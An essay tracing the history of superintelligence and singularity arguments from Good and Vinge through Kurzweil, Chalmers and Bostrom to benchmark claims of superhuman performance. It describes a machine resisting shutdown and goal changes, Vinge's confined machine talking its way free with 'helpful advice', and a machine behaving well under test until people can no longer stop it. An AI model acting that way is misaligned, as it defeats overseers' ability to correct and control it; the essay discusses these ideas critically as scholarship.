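Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out this condition.

Good's condition looks circular. If the machine is docile, people already have it under control, and if it isn't, they would be unwise to trust its advice on how to control it. The condition makes more sense if he meant that a docile first machine could tell people how to control its more intelligent successors. But that still depends on making the first machine docile, and he left that problem open.

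In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". A year later, Wiener's example of a bottle factory showed why an aim can be hard to specify.

Good revised his forecasts several times, and *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) collects them. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was about 24 years away, compared with 20 in his 1959 estimate.

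### Minsky in *Life*

In 1970, *Life* magazine published a version of Good's intelligence explosion, attributed to Marvin Minsky in words he may never have said. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius within months, and a few months later have powers that were "incalculable". According to Darrach, others in the field thought this was a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

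Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach described following Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, as it rolled down a corridor and moved a ramp into place. Bert Raphael, a head of the project, said the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

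Minsky's own account is also uncertain. He later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's estimate that it would take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. In 1967 Minsky had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Historians can quote that very optimistic forecast without relying on Darrach.

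Most computer scientists were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 in Britain and America, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

Darrach also quoted Minsky on why people could not simply unplug a dangerous machine. Once a country relied on a computer for its defence or its whole economy, Minsky supposedly said, turning it off would be "like cutting off its food supply". The point is a good one, whoever made it, and Winner made a similar one about large technical systems in 1977. The article's best-known line about control, that the machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky, resembles Butler's joke about the horse and the dog.

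### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, wrote equations for the intelligence explosion that Good had described in words. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists, a much higher standard than Good's single clever person.

In his equations, *c* is the size of that community, counting people and machines of equal ability, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on machines. At the starting price, *R* = 1 would buy enough machines in a year to equal the whole human community.

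dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In Solomonoff's equation for *c*, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines, and in his equation for *x*, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. He set *A* at 0.1733 so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years.

The two equations together imply that *x* = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this into the equation for *c* gives:

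dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The *c*² term makes the growth hyperbolic, like that of the world population in von Foerster's formula, so the size of the community becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years for *R* = 1, about 11 for *R* = 0.1, and between 21 and 22 for *R* = 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing accounts for most of the growth.

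To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price kept halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036.

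Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Even that estimate is not cautious, because it relies on his equations almost until the point where they fail. By those equations, the community takes more than five years to double and another four and a half to reach ten times its starting size. It passes a hundred times only about six weeks before the infinity point.

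The assumption about research is also doubtful. If *c* rises eighteenfold, the equations make computing improve eighteen times as fast. But in 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping the density of computer chips doubling at about the same rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This makes Solomonoff's 11 years look much too short, though an explosion is still possible, since machines might multiply faster than the problems get harder.

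His equations also apply only once machines can do a computer scientist's job. He thought somebody would first have to find a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years.

### Moravec's children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to work out how much computing a brain does. He started with the retina because researchers could compare the way it detects edges and motion with computer programs. He estimated that matching it would take about a billion calculations a second. He took the whole brain to be 10,000 times as powerful, which gave ten trillion calculations a second. He predicted that if computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

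The hardware Moravec predicted arrived early. By 2017, a graphics card that cost about $700 could do more than ten trillion arithmetic operations a second. But his figure could be used to estimate only when machines might have enough computing power, and only if he was right about the brain. Vinge (1993) reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that most participants in a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak.

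Moravec welcomed the future he expected. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring because they would carry on its knowledge and culture, though not its genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while. Then the machines would leave to seek their fortunes in the universe, and people, their aged parents, would "silently fade away". For anyone who preferred to go with them, he described a robot surgeon that would copy a person's brain into a computer, layer by layer.

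John W. Campbell had given one of the last two people on Earth much the same consolation in 1932. Comparing machines to children has a weakness, because children resemble their parents without anyone arranging it, while a machine gets only what its builders manage to put into it. They might succeed in giving it intelligence but fail to give it any of the qualities that would make it feel like an heir. Moravec's readers might also reasonably have objected that the advice to fade away came from a roboticist.

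### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave "singularity" its present meaning. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he compared the creation of intelligence greater than ours to the centre of a black hole, which known physics cannot describe.

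Vinge made the full case in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He described four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might "wake up", or a large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. All but the last of these required better computers, and the steady progress of hardware persuaded Vinge that one of the four would succeed within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to dates. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

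Vinge thought enhancing people would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch. He reckoned someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped enhancement would also be safer, but he ended up unsure. A reader of his draft told him enhancement would create a sinister elite, and Vinge feared that people, with their long history of deadly competition, might turn out worse than a machine designed to be kind.

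Vinge's sense of "singularity" differs from the one in Ulam's memoir of von Neumann, where the word appears in a remark about the pace of change. Vinge quotes the memoir and observes that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal technical progress. For Vinge, the singularity essentially involved superhuman intelligence causing the change. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

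Vinge also redefined the singularity as the point where people can no longer predict what will happen, because "our models must be discarded". Ulam had described it as the point beyond which human affairs could not go on as we know them. As a novelist, Vinge had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept running into an "opaque wall" across the future, and that the wall was getting closer. Unlike Solomonoff, he did not need a curve that went to infinity, and he called the process an exponential runaway.

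Vinge based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds that did the same at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

This is a reason to expect fast and strange change, and Vinge's argument supports the claim that nobody could write a detailed history of the resulting world in advance. But it doesn't show that nobody can predict any of it. A weak chess player can say that a grandmaster will beat him without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Vinge himself went on to predict, for instance, that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves.

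Vinge said what would show that he was wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because chips would be too complicated for anyone to automate their design. People would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up.

### Confinement

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them, and by examining whatever they produced. Vinge thought confinement would fail even if the machine were faster than a person but no cleverer. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one minute for the masters is almost two years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set him free.

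Vinge called a mind that differs from ours only in speed weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in more than speed, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to one human insight.

The prisoner's extra time is less decisive than it seems, because he cannot learn what is outside the house by thinking longer if nobody lets the information in, and his masters still have to act on his advice. Solomonoff had written that people would be foolish to use any technology they could not understand. Masters who followed that rule would be harder to trick, but they would also get much less of the advice they built him to give.

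Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. He reasoned likewise that a country that banned such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Butler's professor in *Erewhon* had made the same argument about manufacturers, and Vinge added armies. This argument from competition is stronger than the story of the prisoner because it doesn't depend on what a superhuman mind could think of.

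The argument is also determinist, but Vinge did not quite accept its conclusion. "And yet ... we are the initiators," he wrote, comparing people to someone who sets off an avalanche. They might be able to choose where it starts, but they might not know which place is best.

### Helpers, heirs and rivals

Good thought people had to solve the problem of control only once, for the first machine, which could then help with the rest. Moravec didn't think they needed to solve it, any more than parents need to control their grown children. Vinge wanted to solve it but doubted that anyone could. He complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

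Vinge's comparison with rabbits assumes that a more intelligent creature will have purposes of its own. But rabbits did not design us, and people would design at least the first of these machines. The builders could therefore still give such a machine the aim of serving people, as Good hoped, if they knew how and took the time.

In 1998 I. J. Good received an award for computer pioneers and wrote a short biography of himself in the third person. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but James Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it Good recalled the first sentence of his 1965 paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction".

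Barrat calls this a U-turn, but Good had mentioned extermination as early as 1959. He did change his mind about rival countries. In 1962 he imagined that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together, and he wanted a single machine under the United Nations. In 1998 he thought that people were lemmings and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

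## Superintelligence becomes a subject of study, 1998 to 2014

In 1998, Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, published a paper called "How Long Before Superintelligence?" He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and argued that one would exist within the first third of the 21st century.

Few academics joined him at first. Chalmers (2010) observed in *The Singularity* that people had mostly discussed the idea on Internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by an independent group, the Singularity Institute. He thought the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known popular books.

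### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to make the next. His best evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. It shows how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. By his figures, the number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

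In this account, the growth rate itself increases, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. Such growth is extremely fast but, as Kurzweil himself says, never reaches infinity, unlike the hyperbolic growth in von Foerster's population formula. He uses "singularity" to mean a period when change would be so fast that it would look like a rupture in history to anyone who had not merged with the machines.

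The graph shows the price of calculation, so Kurzweil had to relate calculation to intelligence. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 20 million billion calculations a second for one brain. Hans Moravec's estimate had been 2,000 times lower. Kurzweil said such discrepancies hardly matter, and if computing power doubles every year, a factor of 2,000 shifts the predicted date by only eleven years.

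Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of the whole human race in about 2049. In 2023 the best graphics card for that money, adjusted for inflation, did about 660 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, roughly a thirtieth of his estimate for one brain. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the amount of computing a dollar buys had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. It was still growing exponentially, but the growth rate was no longer rising as Kurzweil's law predicted.

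Kurzweil's two most famous dates are 2029 and 2045. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled predicting in 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. The date for the singularity, 2045, comes from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He reckoned that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy as much calculation as all human brains perform, and that the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought this multiple was big enough to change everything, though the growth curve itself does not change that year.

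Kurzweil expected people to share in this power by connecting their brains to the machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 this will multiply our intelligence "a billion fold". The publisher's summary of Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), gives a millionfold increase by the same year. The date probably doesn't depend much on the arithmetic, since it stayed the same when the multiple fell by a factor of a thousand.

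Kurzweil also wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control". Unusually, this did not alarm him, because he expected most people to become part of what humans could no longer control. To those who declined, the superhuman minds would appear as "transcendent servants".

### Milestones and S-curves

Another of Kurzweil's graphs covers the whole history of life. It plots turning points such as the first cells, spoken language and the printing press, and the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. Most of the data came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

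In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how weak the data were. He had collected fourteen lists of milestones. One was his own guesses, and another had no dates, so he added them himself. Some entries came from a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others, and by Modis's account boasted of fifteen independent sources.

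In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) raised a worse problem, which is that people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance had told him that his list of milestones should have included Facebook, but he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. If every generation lists many recent events and few old ones, milestones will always seem to cluster near the present, whether or not change is speeding up.

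Modis's main objection was that nothing grows exponentially for ever, because growth in nature follows an S-curve. To estimate how much growth was left, he used Kurzweil's remark that technology had reached the "knee" of its curve, where growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when you change the vertical scale, so Modis took the word to mean the moment when growth starts to affect society seriously. In oil production, transistor counts and world population, he placed this moment at between 7% and 13% of the final ceiling. On that basis, a technology at its knee can grow at most about fourteenfold.

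This rule works badly for computers, which were already affecting society seriously in 1980, when a dollar bought a tiny fraction of the computing it buys now. Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold after 2012, when a large processor had about 3 billion. In 2023 Apple sold a processor with 92 billion. He thought Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. Modis was surely right that all these curves flatten eventually, but he predicted the timing no better than Kurzweil did.

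In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said he had made the same point about S-curves himself. Each method of building computers follows one, he argued, but computing as a whole kept growing because engineers changed methods. They shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, then changed to transistors, and then to integrated circuits. He complained that Modis's other examples, such as car accidents and AIDS, had nothing to do with information technology, and he put the physical limits of computing trillions of times beyond what computers could then do.

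Modis had already argued that a series of S-curves can add up to one large S-curve, which flattens too. Kurzweil wrongly called this irrelevant. Engineers had changed methods four times without losing speed, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they will find a sixth method in time.

Modis offered a test of whether milestones were speeding up exponentially. If they were, the next three were due by 2018, and by 2022 one would be arriving every six days. Under his S-curve, the next one would arrive in about 2033. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared. This counts against the exponential trend, but identifying milestones takes judgment, and someone else might have included the rise of software that learns from examples.

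### Three schools

Modis had refuted, or at least weakened, one argument for a singularity, but other people used the word for different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), sorted the arguments into three schools in a 2007 essay for the institute's blog.

| School | Advocates | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict when inventions will arrive |
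| Event horizon | Vinge | Nobody can predict anything after the creation of minds smarter than ours |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Yudkowsky | Smarter minds build still smarter ones, in a rapid chain reaction |

Milder versions of these claims support one another. Someone can believe that change is speeding up, that minds smarter than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds would be good at improving themselves. But the strong versions conflict. Kurzweil forecast that in about 2059 one cent would buy the computing power of the human race. By his own timetable, machines smarter than people would have existed for decades by then. If Vinge is right, nobody can know what such machines would do to the price of computing, and if Good is right, they would have cut it far faster than the trend set by human engineers.

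Vinge's strong claim also conflicts with Good's, because anyone who predicts an explosion is predicting something about the smarter machines, namely that they will build even smarter ones.

Yudkowsky was annoyed by people who mashed the three schools together into "Singularity paste", and with good reason, because evidence against one school often doesn't count against the others. If chips stopped improving, Kurzweil's curve would end, but a machine might still find better ways to program the chips it had.

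### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers took the intelligence explosion to be the core meaning of the term, and tried to state Good's argument precisely enough for opponents to say where they disagreed. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

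1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So superintelligence will arrive within centuries, or a little later.

This timetable is much less exciting than Kurzweil's. Chalmers also made every line conditional on there being no "defeaters", which he defined as anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a general loss of interest. He deliberately did not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost empty.

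Chalmers gave two reasons to believe the first premise. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to imitate a machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. He judged intelligence purely by behaviour to avoid arguments about whether a machine could be conscious.

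The second premise requires people to first build AI by a method they can improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not such a method, since, as Chalmers remarked, having better sex does not make the babies geniuses. Nor is copying a brain, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. But people can nearly always improve computer programs and learning methods.

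The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the assumption Good had left unstated. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious threat to it, since each generation of machines might gain less than the one before.

He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggested that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case chosen for its success, and Turing built on the work of many other people.

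Chalmers thought the most likely reason superintelligence might never arrive was that people, or the machines, would decide not to pursue it. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop AI, because a foreign power would then get it first. He doubted that anyone would build human-level AI before about 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He considered software the main obstacle, so he gave little weight to forecasts based on the price of hardware.

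The argument found the academic readers that Good's had lacked. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on it in the same journal.

### From heirs to goals

The prospect of superintelligence raised the question of what goals it would have. Moravec had regarded machines as our children and was content to let them develop as they would. Yudkowsky had once been even more enthusiastic. In a 1996 essay, he expected a singularity by 2021 and wanted it as soon as possible. He later marked the essay obsolete, and by 2001 he had written a book-length plan for "Friendly AI", meaning machines whose builders have deliberately given them benevolent aims.

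Chalmers traced the disagreement to the eighteenth century. David Hume held that reason does not choose our ends, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence makes a mind more rational, we could expect superintelligent machines to be "supermoral as well as superintelligent", and could relax. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but wasn't certain.

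Bostrom based his book *Superintelligence* (2014) on Hume's side of the argument. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might fully understand that its builders never wanted the planet turned into paperclips, but this would not make it adopt their goals.

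The thesis claims only that such a machine is possible, not that engineers are likely to build one or that a machine trained on human writing would pick up no human aims. Bostrom needed a further claim to show why strange goals would be dangerous. He argued, drawing partly on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, that nearly any final goal gives a machine reason to avoid being switched off, to prevent changes to the goal, and to acquire more resources. The paperclip machine would resist being unplugged not out of malice but because it could then make no more paperclips.

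This explained why a machine would disobey, which Butler and Turing had not done. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could shut it when he noticed his mistake, but Bostrom's machine has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

Bostrom kept human performance in virtually all domains of interest as his standard of comparison and described three ways to exceed it. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. He thought any of these could eventually create the other two, so it might not matter much which came first.

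To describe how quickly a machine would improve, he offered a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work itself, that effort grows as the machine becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance grows more slowly than the effort, there is an intelligence explosion. The ratio of the two is useful for clarifying the argument, but nobody knows how to measure either quantity, and Bostrom expects a fairly fast rise based on his judgment of what they would be.

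Bostrom therefore argued that people had to solve what he called the *control problem* before a superintelligence existed. One approach is to limit what the machine can do, for instance by cutting it off from the world or installing alarms that shut it down. Chalmers had recommended keeping early machines in a simulated world and watching how they behaved, though he conceded that a perfectly sealed world would be pointless, since nobody could learn anything from it. More fundamentally, Bostrom argued that good behaviour under test would prove very little, because a machine with the wrong goals would have good reason to behave well while it was weak and people were watching, and to change its conduct once they could no longer stop it.

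The alternative is to choose the machine's goals, which is hard because instructions leave so much out. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom therefore preferred an indirect method, in which the machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. But designers would still have to make following that instruction the machine's goal. Chalmers had pointed out that if a machine learns its behaviour, its designers can influence its values only through its starting state, the learning method and the rewards they give.

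Bostrom's framing of the question matters more than any of his answers. Moravec had asked readers to accept the machines as heirs, whatever they turned out to value. Bostrom treated those values as something engineers would determine, intentionally or carelessly, which returned responsibility to the machines' builders.

### Does intelligence have a scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, which different minds have in different proportions, rather than a single quantity that a machine could have more of. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do, but it makes little sense to ask whether squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

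Chalmers had considered this objection seven years earlier and rebuilt his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version required only an ability that helps its possessor build machines with more of that ability, such as skill at programming. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, it can build a better one, and so on. Whether this matters to anybody else depends on which other abilities increase too. Skill at science may well accompany skill at programming, but wisdom is much less likely to, and Chalmers admitted that abilities found together in people might not be found together in machines.

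Superiority does not require a single scale either. A decathlete who beats another in all ten events is better however the scores are added up. Bostrom's definition works the same way, since it asks for better performance in nearly all domains. Kelly can reply that engineers always have to trade one strength for another, so no design is best at everything. But a superhuman machine only has to be better than people at each thing, and people are subject to trade-offs too. His objection is more damaging to anyone who plots "intelligence" on the vertical axis of a graph and extends the line.

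### Do improvements get harder?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that the question makes sense but doubts that machines will quickly improve themselves to orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that this idea rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions", and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough reason to accept them. He points out that it takes more and more researchers to keep improving computer chips, which also counts against Solomonoff's forecast. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess.

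The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a compressed scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had warned that nearly any explosion disappears on a scale that compresses it enough.

The chip researchers are a better example, but companies can hire people only so fast, whereas machine researchers could copy themselves. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops through which machines might speed up their own improvement, by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chip factories. If better software proves too hard to find, the other two loops might still produce an explosion. But an explosion that had to wait for new factories would be far less sudden than Good or Vinge imagined.

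Thorstad has shown that people who believe in an intelligence explosion need an argument that most of them have not supplied, though he does not rule out an explosion. Whether one can happen depends on how fast the difficulties grow compared with the researchers, which nobody had measured when Chalmers and Bostrom wrote.

AI researchers were just as divided. Katja Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. It asked them about the argument that AI will do nearly all research and development, creating a feedback loop that makes technical progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Grace and her colleagues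 repeated the question in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The share giving the argument at least an even chance had risen only to slightly more than half, although AI had changed enormously in the seven years between the surveys.

### Religion and ideology

Some scholars have been more interested in why people find the argument attractive than in whether it is sound. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the hope of perfection through machines back to medieval monks, who thought the useful arts could help restore what Adam lost in the Fall. He followed the idea through Francis Bacon to the builders of rockets and thinking machines, mostly by quoting what they wrote. Many of them did have religious hopes, but this is harder to show for engineers who never mentioned any.

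Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, focused on Moravec and Kurzweil in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared their popular books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec worked. In both the books and the apocalypses, he found unhappiness with the limits of this world and an expectation that a new one, where people will have better bodies, will soon replace it. The comparison suits Kurzweil well. According to TIME, he reportedly takes 80 pills a day in the hope of living long enough to escape death. It suits Bostrom less well, since he expects disaster unless people solve a technical problem first, and he does not promise that they will.

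In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the seven movements in the acronym descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build general AI. The movements include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings by technology, and effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. Gebru and Torres cite shared members, donors and ideas as evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The links are real, but people in these movements want very different things. Some fund AI companies, and others, including Yudkowsky, want to stop those companies.

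One reply is that an argument's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion while looking for God's geometry in the heavens. A reader who detests every movement in the acronym can still check Chalmers's premises one at a time. In 2007, Yudkowsky was already complaining about people who dismissed the singularity as "geek religion" without noticing any of the three theses.

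Motives can still be a reason for suspicion if they lead to detectable errors. Someone who longs to be rescued from death might predict that rescue will come just in time, and Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using 95 forecasts of human-level AI. They found no tendency for forecasters to choose dates just before their own likely deaths, but more than a third of the forecasts put AI between 15 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

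In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin made the same joke in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), which reissued his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke is a fair comment on the older forecasts, but it describes 2026 poorly, because machines already did much of what those forecasters had been waiting for.

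Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on anyone's intellectual ancestry. They point out that engineers can test a machine built for a particular job because they know what the job is, but nobody can write a list of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

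## "Superhuman" as a test result, 1997 to 2026

A chess program only plays chess, so people can test it by playing against it. Writers had used "superhuman" for machines that nobody had built, but for games, these tests turned it into a result that anyone could look up. Researchers later tried to test for superhuman performance in language, medicine and science, where it is much harder to say which human result a machine has to beat.

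### Matches and ratings

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 was weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. A player exactly as strong as Kasparov would have had an even chance of winning at least two of the three decisive games.

Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one. A player only as good as Lee would do at least that well against him about one time in five. But by early 2017 an improved version had won all 60 fast games it played online against leading professionals, which a player only as good as they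 were would essentially never do.

Researchers also use Elo ratings, which combine the results of many games. The best chess programs are rated about 718 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. That gap implies odds of about 62 to 1 in the programs' favor, so Carlsen could expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games. The exact figure is uncertain because programs are rated almost entirely on games against other programs, and people on games against people, but there is no doubt that the programs would win.

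### The levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for every sort of task, with levels based on percentiles. The top level, "superhuman", means better than all humans. The scale also separates systems that do one kind of task from general ones. A general system at the top level would be an artificial superintelligence, the kind of system Bostrom had described, and the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* marks that category "not yet achieved".

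The labels are less exact than the percentages make them look. That table puts AlphaGo and Deep Blue at the second-highest level, and AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, at the top. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the same scale but calls AlphaGo superhuman. It also gives the top threshold as more than 100% of people, which no machine could reach. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, call even Deep Blue a "domain-specific" superintelligence, a term they take from Bostrom.

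Nobody can test a machine against all humans. In chess this hardly matters, because a program that easily beats the champion will also beat weaker players. Most other skills have no comparable ranking of people, so the human score comes from whoever the researchers recruited.

### Human scores at $3.60 an hour

By the early 2020s, natural language understanding (NLU) programs were outscoring people on popular tests of reading and reasoning. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined where the human scores came from in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). They studied SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tasks on which the human entry had slipped to eighth place. The leading programs beat people on six of the ten.

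The human score for one of those six, a reading task, came from online workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour. In nearly all the tasks, the programs also took the whole test while people took only a sample of it, in one case 3%.

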